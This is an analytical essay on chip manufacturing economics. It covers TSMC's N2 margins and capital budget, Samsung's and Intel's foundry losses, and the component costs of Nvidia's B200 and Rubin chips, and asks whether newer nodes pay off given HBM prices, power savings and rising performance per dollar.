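TSMC's N2 is at the beginning of this cycle. TSMC does not publish margins by node, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. N2 made up 8 percent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Huang had forecast that it would take 3 to 4 points off the company's gross margin in the second half of the year. To have that effect, N2's margin must be 38 to 50 points below that of the rest of the business, or about 20 to 32 percent. The estimate depends on a forecast for two quarters, and N2's actual margin in the third quarter could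 easily have been ten points higher. Even then it would be well below the 54 percent of the full line above.

Huang expected N3's margin to pass the company average in the second half of 2026, about four years after production began. The wait is that long partly because the average has been rising. If N2 follows the same path, its margin will catch up around 2029.

### TSMC's accounts

TSMC set its 2026 capital budget at $52 billion to $56 billion in January, told investors in April to expect the top of that range, and raised it to $60 billion to $64 billion in July. About 70 to 80 percent goes to advanced nodes. 张 reports that TSMC kept the budget unchanged in October and raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to about 44 percent.

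| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $90 billion | $122 billion | about $176 billion (forecast) |
| Capital expenditure | $29.8 billion | $40.9 billion | $60–64 billion (budget) |
| Capital expenditure as a share of revenue | 33% | 34% | 34–36% |
| Gross margin | 56.1% | 59.9% | 66.2%, 67.7% and 66.4% in the first three quarters |

TSMC has doubled its factory spending in two years, but its sales have grown about as fast, so spending has stayed at about a third of revenue. For now, TSMC is avoiding the risk implied by Rock's law, that factory costs will outgrow sales.

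Margins rose for a similar reason. In January TSMC expected its depreciation to grow by a high-teens percentage in 2026, while its revenue is on course to grow by 44 percent. Depreciation therefore takes up a smaller share of revenue than in 2025, even though new factories are more expensive. Prices mattered less in at least one quarter. According to *TSMC postQ* (Qasim and Tyagi, 2026), TSMC shipped 4.8 percent more wafers in the second quarter than analysts had forecast and used 96.6 percent of its capacity, but its average wafer price was lower than forecast.

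TSMC's return on equity, which is net profit divided by the money shareholders have in the company, was 35.4 percent in 2025 and 45.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so it easily passes the return test. But these profits come mostly from past investments. N3, N5 and N7 brought in 71 percent of wafer revenue in that quarter, and TSMC committed to those nodes well before the size of the current AI boom was clear. The factories in the 2026 budget will have to earn back their cost later in the decade.

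That makes TSMC's demand forecasts very important. Wei says it takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, build capacity for it and reach volume production. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction or planned over the next few years, 13 of them in Taiwan. Its total for Arizona is now $265 billion, but Wei would not give a schedule and told analysts that the timing depends on the market. TSMC can therefore slow down, so the $265 billion is best read as an upper limit that it can reach if customers keep ordering.

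Customers have reason to exaggerate their needs when chips are scarce, as Wei acknowledged in July: "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC discounts the total demand that customers report, and sends its own staff to check the progress of construction and power supply at US data centers so that its chips don't end up in storage. Wei expects demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030 but would not rule out a dip before then.

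Analysts expect spending to keep rising. 张 cites an average forecast of $75 billion for TSMC's capital expenditure in 2027, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. For that spending to stay at 34 percent of revenue, TSMC's sales would have to grow by about 25 percent under the average forecast and about 50 percent under UBS's. After the July increase, analysts cut their forecasts of TSMC's free cash flow (the cash left after capital expenditure), and the company's shares fell.

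### A policy of not charging the most it could

TSMC could probably charge much more, because demand far exceeds supply. In July, a Deutsche Bank analyst suggested that demand for 3-nanometer and newer chips was 30 to 50 percent above what TSMC could supply. Wei wouldn't give a number but called the gap "very big".

TSMC describes its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic". Wei's explanation was that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase, and that TSMC needs a margin large enough to pay for expansion. Memory makers have done the opposite. Wei mentioned a memory company with an 86 percent gross margin and admitted to being jealous. (TSMC is still raising its prices, but by percentages, not multiples.)

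The policy is also good business, because a customer who pays 10 percent more for a wafer will probably stay, while one who pays five times as much has a strong reason to spend money on getting Samsung's or Intel's process to work. Huang's long-term targets are a gross margin of 56 percent or higher and a return on equity in the high twenties, both averaged over good and bad years. Both are far below the 2026 results, so TSMC does not seem to regard its present returns as normal.

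### Samsung and Intel

Samsung's foundry has lost billions of dollars a year since 2022. Farooqui (2026), in *Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit after four years*, attributes the losses to Samsung not winning enough orders to earn a return on its fabs. In June 2026, TechNews' *台積電產能滿載轉單效應浮現，三星晶圓代工部門預計第三季轉虧為盈* relayed a Korean newspaper's forecast that the foundry would turn a profit in the third quarter, partly because its 2-nanometer yield had improved.

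*삼성전자 107조 벌었는데···이익 99% 반도체 쏠림* (고, 2026) reports that Samsung's foundry and its chip design unit, System LSI, both lost money in a quarter when the company made a record 107 trillion won. Samsung does not report the foundry separately, but the two units' combined loss can be roughly estimated. Memory earned about 110 trillion won (고, 2026, *메모리 홀로 110조···삼성전자 107조 영업익의 그림자*), while the whole chip division earned 106.5 trillion (박, 2026, *삼성전자 DX, 두 분기 연속 적자…스마트폰 6천억원·가전 2천억원 손실*). The difference is a loss of around 3.5 trillion won, or $2 billion to $3 billion. The memory figure is rounded, so the loss could be half a trillion won larger or smaller.

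Intel's foundry lost $1.9 billion in the same quarter (Hsiao, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, 2026). Its revenue, including sales to Intel's own product divisions, rose 58 percent from a year earlier to $6.7 billion (Xinhua, *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct*, 2026). The foundry therefore lost about 28 cents per dollar of revenue, while TSMC made an operating profit of nearly 59 cents per dollar.

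Intel has cut costs on 18A, its most advanced node in production, by 40 percent. Hsiao adds that the savings are reaching Intel's products and its foundry at different speeds, and that Intel's work for outside customers is unfinished. Cheaper processing helps, but a foundry also needs to make enough wafers to spread out the depreciation of its factories, and Intel still has to win most of the outside customers it needs for that.

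Simon-Kucher, a consultancy, counts a dozen manufacturers competing at the leading edge in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026. It warns that if chipmakers price their work too low, they will underinvest and more of them will drop out. Simon-Kucher sells pricing advice to chip companies, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and the record of the two struggling foundries doesn't really support it. Farooqui blames Samsung's losses on a lack of orders, and higher prices would hardly have attracted more.

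### Does scaling pay, or does a near-monopoly?

TSMC may be profitable because smaller transistors are worth so much to AI companies that a new node repays its cost even when each transistor gets more expensive. Or it may be profitable because customers have almost no other supplier, in which case it would make money on whatever it sold them.

The losses at Samsung and Intel show that spending on a new node does not guarantee a return, which counts against the first reading as a general rule. Both companies have 2-nanometer-class processes with the same kind of new transistor, yet both are losing money during the strongest demand for advanced chips the industry has seen.

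TSMC's near-monopoly cannot fully explain its high margin either. The company already dominated the leading edge in 2024, when its gross margin was 56 percent. The margin has since risen by more than ten points, though no major competitor has left the market. The rise came from demand, which filled TSMC's factories. Memory is an even better counterexample, because three companies compete in high-bandwidth memory and at least one memory maker has had a higher margin than TSMC has ever reported. A shortage can produce very high margins even in an industry with several sellers, and advanced logic chips are in short supply too.

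I think a third factor, the volume of good wafers, matters most, and it connects the two readings. An N2 line costs nearly the same whoever builds it. If TSMC fills its line and a rival fills only half of its own, the rival's depreciation is about $10,000 higher per wafer, before counting the dies it loses to lower yield. At TSMC's price, the rival earns a much thinner margin and has less money for the next node. This gap widens as factories become more expensive. Expensive scaling therefore helps create the near-monopoly that makes scaling profitable for the leading company.

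Money alone does not seem to break this cycle. Samsung's memory business earns far more than a foundry would need, and Intel has strong support from the US government, but neither has closed the gap so far. Wei says customers must work with a foundry for about five years, first on test chips and then on capacity, before they can rely on a new process. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but even Terafab, the chip factory project backed by Elon Musk, has been talking to TSMC about a partnership, and TSMC insists on running any plant they share.

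TSMC's shortage of 2-nanometer wafers may give other chipmakers their best chance in years. Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung because TSMC cannot make enough of the wafers, according to *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026). If Samsung's yield is good enough to win their orders, its factories would fill up and its cost per wafer would drop quickly. This would have little effect on TSMC at first, since it can sell every wafer it makes. But if demand fell after TSMC's new fabs opened, it would have to compete for orders with a rival that had learned to keep its factories full. TSMC would also have higher fixed costs by then, because its 2026 budget alone will add about $12 billion a year in depreciation.

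## What does an AI chip cost to make, and is the newest node worth its price?

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell AI chip, costs about $6,400 to make and sells for $30,000 to $40,000. Its logic dies, the part that a new node improves, account for only about $900 of that cost, so a more expensive wafer adds little to the total. The newest node will probably make up for the extra cost through lower power use or higher speed. The saving is small, though, and Nvidia could take much of it by applying its usual markup to the more expensive silicon.

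### The parts of a B200

Nvidia does not publish what its chips cost to make. The $6,400 estimate for the B200 comes from Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gave each one a range, then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges and added up the costs of the parts.

| Part | Estimated cost | Basis |
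|---|---|---|
| HBM | $2,900 | 192 gigabytes at about $15 each |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging revenue, per chip |
| Packaging losses | about $1,000 | Good dies and memory lost in failed packages |
| Logic dies | $900 | Two dies of about 800 square millimeters |
| Other parts | about $500 | Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing |

The last figure is what remains of the $6,400 after the other four.

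The logic cost is easy to reproduce. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer costs $17,000 at 4NP, the version of N4 that TSMC uses for Blackwell. A standard approximation for the number of dies on a wafer allows for those lost at the round edge:

dies per wafer = π × diameter² ÷ (4 × die area) − π × diameter ÷ √(2 × die area)

For a 300-millimeter wafer and an 800-square-millimeter die, this gives about 65 dies. At a yield of 60 percent, 39 of them work, so each working die costs about $436 and the pair costs about $870. Epoch AI's figure is slightly higher because its yield range of 40 to 70 percent extends further below 60 than above it. At 40 percent the two dies would cost about $1,300, and at 70 percent about $750.

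The packaging estimate is less certain because TSMC does not disclose what it charges for CoWoS. Epoch AI started with TSMC's revenue from advanced packaging, assigned 70 to 85 percent of it to CoWoS, took Nvidia's part of that, and divided by 4.5 million to 5 million Blackwell chips. Nvidia reportedly uses 63 to 70 percent of CoWoS capacity, but its packages are large and complex, so its share of CoWoS revenue could be up to 1.3 times its share of capacity.

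Failed packages add almost as much to a chip's cost as the packaging itself. When a finished package fails its test, the logic dies and memory inside it are lost too. If 80 percent of packages work, these failures raise the cost of logic and memory per good chip from $3,800 to $4,750, a loss of $950. Memory accounts for about three quarters of the loss. Epoch AI estimates the loss at between $420 and $1,700, because it could only place the packaging yield between 65 and 95 percent. Nvidia had low packaging yields early in Blackwell's production and has improved them since.

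A chip that costs $6,400 to make and sells for $32,000 has a gross margin of 80 percent. Nvidia's margin on Blackwell is probably lower, because it sells most of these chips inside servers and racks with other parts that have lower margins. The estimate also leaves out research, software and networking.

### Memory takes a growing share

The B200 is typical of recent AI chips. Epoch AI also estimated the cost of every AI chip that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon designed, and multiplied each cost by the number of chips produced.

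| Share of spending on components | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

The estimates are uncertain, but even if every error pointed the same way, memory would have made up at least 54 percent of component spending at the end of 2025, and logic at most 19 percent. The four companies spent about $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for roughly $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

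Memory's share grew mainly because designers put more of it on each chip. The H100 had 80 gigabytes, the B200 has 192, and its successor, the B300, has 288. Logic's share stayed steady while the total bill more than doubled, so the companies also spent much more on logic dies.

Wafers' steady 13 percent share of component costs matters most in judging whether a node is worth its price. If TSMC raised wafer prices by half, the components of an average AI chip would cost about 6 or 7 percent more, whereas a doubling of HBM prices would make them cost 63 percent more.

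### HBM prices for 2027

HBM prices are set to more than double. Customers buy HBM mostly on annual contracts, and Samsung has asked its main customers for about $4 per gigabit of HBM4, the newest generation, for delivery in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *三星HBM4报价超前代3倍* (2026). HBM3E, the generation in the B200, sells for about $1.50. The price per gigabyte (eight gigabits) would rise from about $12 to $32.

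Samsung's figure is an asking price, but a report on its rival SK Hynix gives nearly the same number. According to 박 (2026), in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*, industry contacts at a memory conference told the investment bank Cantor that SK Hynix would charge Nvidia $32 per gigabyte for HBM4, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40. Earlier rumors had put Nvidia's price in the low $20s, supposedly because SK Hynix had given its largest customer a big discount to keep Samsung out.

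*HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) cites memory industry sources who said in July that prices could more than double. TrendForce now expects the average HBM price to rise 121 percent in 2027. Part of that increase comes from customers switching to HBM4, so the same product will not necessarily cost 121 percent more.

If the B200's 192 gigabytes of memory had cost $32 each instead of $15, the chip would have cost about $3,300 more to make. That is over seven times what a 50 percent increase in the wafer price would have added.

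Chip designers are responding by using less memory. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects them to consider stacks of eight memory dies instead of twelve. The smaller stack costs 10 to 20 percent more per gigabyte because the cost of its base die is spread over fewer gigabytes, but the whole stack costs 20 to 27 percent less, for a third less memory. Cantor's contacts said that Nvidia wants the smaller stacks because HBM is scarce, and that using less on each chip lets it keep shipping about 15 million chips.

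### What a Rubin rack costs, and to whom

According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), Nvidia makes Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, at 3 nanometers. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of HBM4 and two logic dies, each as large as one lithography exposure allows. Nvidia's main product is a rack, the VR200 NVL72, which combines 72 Rubin chips with 36 of its Vera processors and the switches that connect them.

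Morgan Stanley estimates that one Nvidia Vera Rubin rack costs $7,803,148, of which $2,001,600 is memory, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*. Memory costs 435 percent more than in the previous rack, the GB300. The bank labels its table a bill of materials, but the numbers are what cloud companies pay, including Nvidia's markup, so they can't be compared directly with the $6,400 production cost of a B200. The rack has 72 Rubin chips, so it costs about $108,000 for each chip and its share of the rack's other parts.

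Another investment bank, Bernstein, puts the rack at $9.1 million. It thinks the lower estimate rests on old memory prices, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. Bernstein gets close to $7.8 million if it assumes HBM4 costs about $16.60 per gigabyte, but it expects the price to reach $53 in 2027 and Nvidia to pass on the increase.

A rack holds 20,736 gigabytes of HBM4, so raising the memory's price from $16.60 to $53 per gigabyte adds about $755,000 to Nvidia's costs. That explains only part of the gap between the two estimates, since Bernstein's price for the rack is $1.3 million higher. Either Nvidia would charge about $1.70 for each extra dollar it spends on memory, or Bernstein also raised its prices for other memory in the rack. Bernstein's $53 looks high next to the $32 that Cantor reported. At $32, the HBM would cost Nvidia about $320,000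 more than at $16.60, which would put the rack at around $8.1 million without a markup on the increase.

Nvidia itself pays about $660,000 for the HBM in the same rack, at $32 per gigabyte. Most reports put the price of an N3 wafer between $20,000 and $27,000. At a 60 percent yield, the two logic dies in a Rubin chip then cost $1,000 to $1,400, and all 144 logic dies in the rack cost $74,000 to $100,000. These dies, which do the AI arithmetic, make up about 1 percent of what the buyer pays for the rack.

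### What a more expensive wafer adds to the price

Rumored wafer prices rise by about 50 percent from N3 to N2 and again from N2 to A14. If the B200's wafers had cost 50 percent more, its two logic dies would have cost about $440 more. If Nvidia added only that extra cost to the chip's $32,000 price, the price would rise by 1.4 percent.

If Nvidia instead wanted to keep its margin at 80 percent, it would have to charge five dollars more for every extra dollar of cost, which would raise the price by about $2,200, or nearly 7 percent. Both figures would be about a quarter higher if they included the dies lost in failed packages.

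Nvidia could easily afford the smaller increase, which would lower its margin on the chip from 80 percent to about 79. No public evidence shows which choice Nvidia makes when wafer prices rise. With demand this strong, it can probably charge whatever a faster chip is worth to the buyer, and the cost of the wafer may have little effect on the price.

The $440 also overstates the cost of moving a given design to a new node, because its dies shrink.

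### Does lower power use repay the extra silicon?

TSMC told investors in July 2026 that A14 would use 25 to 30 percent less power than N2 at the same speed, or run 10 to 15 percent faster at the same power. It gives the same percentages for N2 over N3E. A buyer who chooses the lower power saves on electricity and needs less data center capacity for each chip.

If a chip with two 800-square-millimeter dies on N2 moved to A14 with the same design, the nearly 20 percent higher density would shrink each die to about 670 square millimeters, and a wafer would hold about 80 dies instead of 65. Yield would rise from 60 to 65 percent if both nodes had the same defect density. The two dies cost about $1,540 on N2 at $30,000 per wafer, and would cost about $1,730 on A14 at $45,000 per wafer, the highest reported price. Yield will probably be worse early in a node's life, so the table also shows the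 result at 50 percent.

| A14 yield | Price increase if Nvidia adds only its cost | Price increase if Nvidia keeps an 80% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | $190 | $950 |
| 50% | $700 | $3,500 |

The power savings apply only to the logic, not to the HBM or the links between chips. Rubin draws 1,800 to 2,300 watts, depending on how the buyer sets it, so 2,000 watts is a reasonable figure for this kind of chip. Nvidia does not publish how much power each part uses. If the logic uses half of the 2,000 watts, A14 saves 250 to 300 watts.

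A one-kilowatt load running nonstop for five years uses 43,800 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $3,500 at 8 cents each. If the building, with its power and cooling equipment, costs $12,000 per kilowatt and lasts fifteen years, five years of it cost another $4,000. Both prices are round assumptions, and actual prices vary a good deal from site to site. Electricity and the building together cost $7,500 per kilowatt over the chip's life, so A14 saves the buyer about $1,900 to $2,250 per chip.

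The saving is larger than the price increase in three of the table's four cases. If Nvidia raises the price only by its added cost, the buyer gains substantially even at the lower yield. If Nvidia keeps its full margin, the buyer gains about $1,000 to $1,300 at the higher yield and loses about $1,250 to $1,600 at the lower one. Nvidia's pricing therefore matters more than the cost of the silicon.

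The result holds under fairly different assumptions. If logic draws only 30 percent of the power, A14 saves $1,125 to $1,350, still more than every price increase in the table except the $3,500 one. If electricity and construction cost half as much, the saving at a 50 percent logic share is $940 to $1,125, about the same as the $950 increase. The calculation somewhat overstates A14's savings because it doesn't discount later savings and assumes that the chip always runs at full power. It also ignores the electricity used for cooling, which understates them.

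Moving from N3E to N2 gives the same power savings and adds about as much to the cost of the silicon. If an N3 wafer costs $20,000, the same design costs about $210 more on N2 at equal defect density. If the N3 wafer costs $26,000, the design costs about $100 less on N2, because the smaller dies more than make up for the higher wafer price.

These savings are small compared with the total cost of owning the chip. If a Rubin chip's share of the rack costs $108,000 and two kilowatts over five years cost $15,000, A14 would save less than 2 percent of the total. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) also found that hardware cost much more than energy. With the hardware's cost spread over its life, AI chips made up an average of 44 percent of the hardware and energy cost of training leading models, the rest of the servers 29 percent, networking 17 percent and energy 9 percent.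 In the example here, electricity is about 6 percent of the combined cost of hardware and electricity.

Construction probably matters more than the electricity bill. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates the cost of building a 400-megawatt data center and running it for three years, and treats electricity as negligible next to construction and hardware. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, reaches a similar conclusion from a model of 85 countries. The cost of producing computing differs by only 12 to 20 percent among them, because most of that cost is hardware, which sells at world prices.

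Even so, some buyers give up speed to save power. Chu and colleagues report that several large cloud companies and AI labs run their chips below maximum power. Running Rubin at 2,300 watts instead of 1,800 raises a rack's power use by 20 percent but performance by much less.

### The same calculation in 2020

The 2020 CSET report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann made an earlier version of this comparison, also combining the price of a chip with the electricity it uses. The choice was easy then because each new node down to 7 nanometers made a chip cheaper both to buy and to run. In the table reproduced in *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000*, a large chip cost $331 at 16 nanometers, $274 at 10 and $233 at 7. At 5 nanometers the price rose for the first time, by $5.

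That $5 bought a 30 percent cut in power. At the same 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that saves about $190 of electricity for a 300-watt chip running for three years, or $38 for each extra dollar of silicon. Moving from N2 to A14 saves $530 to $630 of electricity over three years for an extra $190 of silicon, about $3 per dollar, even assuming the higher yield and no markup. The newest node is still worth buying, but its return per extra dollar is less than a tenth of what it was.

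CSET's tenfold advantage for the newest AI chips is much bigger, but it covers a jump across many generations. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) counts every node from 16 nanometers down as state of the art, and the jump starts from chips whose electricity cost more than the chips themselves. The figure is therefore little help in deciding whether to move from one recent node to the next.

The gains per node will probably keep shrinking, because a growing part of the power goes to things that a new node hardly improves. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processors for running language models, compares the energy of basic operations at 45 nanometers and at a much later node. At the later node, arithmetic used 2.1 to 4.3 times less energy, and reading a small block of on-chip memory used 1.3 to 2.4 times less. The energy needed to send a signal along a wire of a given length fell by less than a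 factor of two. Reaching external memory over a conventional connection took the same energy at both nodes, and the improvement there came from HBM and the packaging that goes with it.

### Faster logic, unchanged memory

A buyer can also use the new node for higher speed instead of lower power. A14's 10 to 15 percent speed gain is potentially worth more than the power saving because it gets more work out of the rest of the rack, which costs far more than the logic. But a faster logic die helps only when it isn't waiting for data.

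*Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, measures how much waiting limits a new node. It divides a program's running time into shares limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by delays in small, dependent steps, and speeds each one up separately:

speedup = 1 ÷ (arithmetic share ÷ its speedup + bandwidth share ÷ its speedup + delay share ÷ its speedup)

One example is a language model that spends 64 percent of its time limited by arithmetic, 26 percent by bandwidth and 10 percent by delays. Moving from 12 to 3 nanometers makes the arithmetic 14.5 times faster, because 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits fit on the chip and each runs 2.2 times as fast. The bandwidth share doesn't speed up, since designers can attach the same HBM at either node. Delays improve by a factor of about 2.6. The whole program runs only 2.9 times faster, compared with the 8 times one might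 expect from three doublings of density. Even with infinitely fast arithmetic, it would run only about 3.3 times faster.

The study finds that moving from 7 to 3 nanometers lets a chip do 1.45 times as much language-model work, while a wafer costs 1.55 times as much. Logic is about 14 percent of the cost of a chip like the B200, so the more expensive wafer adds about 8 percent to the cost of the whole chip, for 45 percent more work. If a buyer paid only for silicon, the newer node would be a slightly worse deal.

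The model seems fairly reliable for language models. It predicted that Nvidia's A100 would run the language model BERT 2.3 times as fast as the older V100, and the measured speedup was 2.1 times. It also overestimated the speedup for four of the other five programs the researchers tried, most of all for DLRM, a recommendation system (1.8 times predicted, 1.2 measured). The true benefit of a new node may therefore be somewhat smaller than 1.45. The researchers draw a different lesson, that chip designers could gain more by specializing chips on old nodes.

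By the same method, a program would run 6 to 9 percent faster on A14 if arithmetic takes 64 percent of the running time and becomes 10 to 15 percent faster, and nothing else changes. If wafers cost 50 percent more, the dies stay the same size and Nvidia keeps its full margin, the chip costs 7 percent more. Chips make up 44 percent of the cost of hardware and energy, so that total rises by 3 percent. With the speedup, each computation costs 3 to 6 percent less. If Nvidia passes on only its own cost increase, the saving is 5 to 8 percent.

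So A14 would pass the computation test even on terms that favor the seller. It would fail if arithmetic were the bottleneck for less than about a quarter to a third of the program's running time. That can happen when a chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, because for each token the chip must read much of the model from memory but does little arithmetic on it.

### When packaging or memory is scarce

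The calculations so far assume that a buyer can get as many chips as it wants at the going price, but shortages of other parts have limited how many AI chips companies could make. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025 was advanced packaging. Figures that Epoch AI collected from trade sources show that TSMC could package roughly 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. The added capacity eased the shortage, and memory became the bottleneck in 2025.

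Logic was never as scarce as packaging or memory. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers. The other wafers went to phones, PCs and other products. An AI chip designer that needed more logic could outbid other customers for existing wafers, but for packaging and HBM it had to wait for suppliers to build more capacity. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines.

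Packaging is also short again. TSMC's Wei said in July 2026 that the company's tight packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth. Asked about EMIB-T, Intel's rival packaging technology, Wei welcomed it as a way to take some of the load off TSMC and help it sell more wafers. TSMC plans to spend 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

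These shortages make the newest node more attractive. If a company can get only a million packages and a fixed amount of HBM, it can get more computing out of them only by improving the design or the logic dies. Saving $440 on the silicon in a package makes little sense when the company can't easily replace the package and can sell it for over $30,000. This may explain the rush to N2 better than any saving on electricity.

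The value of saving power also depends on what is scarce. Lowering a chip's total power by 12.5 to 15 percent lets a site with a fixed electricity supply install 14 to 18 percent more chips. For most of 2024 and 2025, the extra capacity would have been very valuable, because power for data centers was the most common limit on AI companies' growth, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated that xAI's Colossus had $7 billion of hardware on 300 megawatts, so each spare kilowatt could run about $23,000 of hardware. CNAS finds that in 2026 the tightest limit is shifting to chip production. A buyer who can't get more chips has little use for spare power and would do better to run its existing chips faster.

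Logic wafers may be the next part to run short, because Rubin and other new AI chips are moving to 3 nanometers, where AI companies will compete directly with phone makers for capacity. Epoch AI expects this to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. Wafer prices would then matter more than they do now. But at a 60 percent yield, the price of an N3 wafer would have to rise a long way, to about $180,000, before the logic in a Rubin chip cost as much as its HBM does at $32 per gigabyte.

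## Why does computing per dollar still improve?

AI chips give buyers more computing per dollar every year, even though transistors have probably stopped getting cheaper. Designers found ways to do more arithmetic with the same silicon, and Nvidia began selling two logic dies for much less than twice the price of one. Smaller transistors account for a modest part of the gain, and several of the bigger sources are nearly used up.

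### What the average dollar bought

In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar across 24 AI chips grew by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent a year. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total peak speed of all the chips sold by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars, so popular chips count for more than rare ones.

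The growth came in spurts. The averages below follow from Epoch AI's estimates of sales and prices.

| Quarter | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 0.9 | 0% |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.3 | 20% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 2.0 | 60% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.3 | 79% |

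Until mid-2024, average performance per dollar rose by only about 6 percent a year. Most of the money went to the H100, whose price fell slowly, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Some went to the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules and that gave about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. The average then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell replaced the H100.

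Growth is so uneven that the 49 percent figure depends on how one measures the trend. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent a year. A much longer comparison supports the higher figure, though it involves only two chips. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and is roughly 200 times as fast. It therefore provides 37 times as much computing per dollar, an improvement of 49 percent a year over nine years.

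Epoch AI measures a chip's performance by multiplying its peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The H100 can do one quadrillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or two quadrillion on 8-bit numbers, and both come to 16 quadrillion bit-operations a second. A chip therefore doesn't score higher just because it works on numbers with fewer bits. The measure leaves out how fast memory delivers data and chips exchange results, and how well software uses the hardware. The prices cover the chip but not the server around it. For the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, Epoch AI uses what the companies pay their suppliers, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

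An earlier study by Epoch AI, published in 2022, found slower progress. Across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, performance per dollar on 32-bit numbers grew about 33 percent a year, doubling every 2.46 years. For the 26 models that machine learning researchers commonly used, it grew 40 percent a year, doubling every 2.07 years. Epoch AI suspected that part of this difference came from researchers switching to better chips.

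The newer rate may not mean that improvement has sped up. The 2022 study counted every model equally, regardless of sales, and its 95 percent interval for machine learning chips works out to 25 to 57 percent a year, which overlaps heavily with the newer interval. Still, performance per dollar has grown at least about as fast as before since the time when most analysts think transistors stopped getting cheaper.

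### Two generations on nearly the same node

Nvidia's move from Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, to Blackwell is close to a natural experiment. TSMC makes both in its 5-nanometer family, so the node hardly changed, and any large improvement must have come from something else.

Epoch AI finds that the GB200, the first Blackwell chip Nvidia sold in full racks, had 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar, and its successor, the GB300, had 2.33 times. Dividing each chip's speed by its performance per dollar gives the price Epoch AI must have used.

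| | H100 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large logic dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Peak speed (quadrillion bit-operations per second) | 16 | 40 | 60 |
| Implied price | $26,000 | $37,000 | $42,000 |
| Peak speed per dollar | 1 | 1.76 | 2.33 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Each GB200 die is 1.25 times as fast as the H100's single die. The rest of the gain comes from a lower price per die, about $18,500 for a GB200, while an H100 costs $26,000, or 1.4 times as much. Nvidia could afford the lower price because a second die costs it only about $450, by Epoch AI's estimate for the B200, though the chip also needs more packaging and memory. Nvidia could have kept most of the gain by charging more.

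The GB300 is an even clearer comparison because it has the same number of dies as the GB200 and uses the same 4NP process. It does 50 percent more 4-bit arithmetic. According to *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025), Nvidia removed some of the circuits for longer numbers and used the space for 4-bit ones. A buyer whose model needs 16-bit numbers gets none of that increase and still pays about $5,000 more.

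Current asking prices suggest a similar improvement. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* lists new eight-chip servers at $68,035 per chip with the B300, which is similar to the GB300, and $40,555 per chip with the H100. The B300 server costs 1.68 times as much, compared with 1.61 times for the chips alone in Epoch AI's data. If the B300 matches the GB300's speed, it provides about 2.2 times as much computing per dollar as the H100.

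The gain is smaller for a whole data center. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese AI companies would pay about 50 percent more for training if they matched the best US supercomputers using the H200, an H100 with more memory. Blackwell's advantage in training is therefore about 1.5 times. IFP also dismissed Nvidia's marketing claim that Blackwell runs models 30 times faster than the H200, because the claim ignored prices and compared Blackwell's best case with the worst case for Hopper, the H200's generation.

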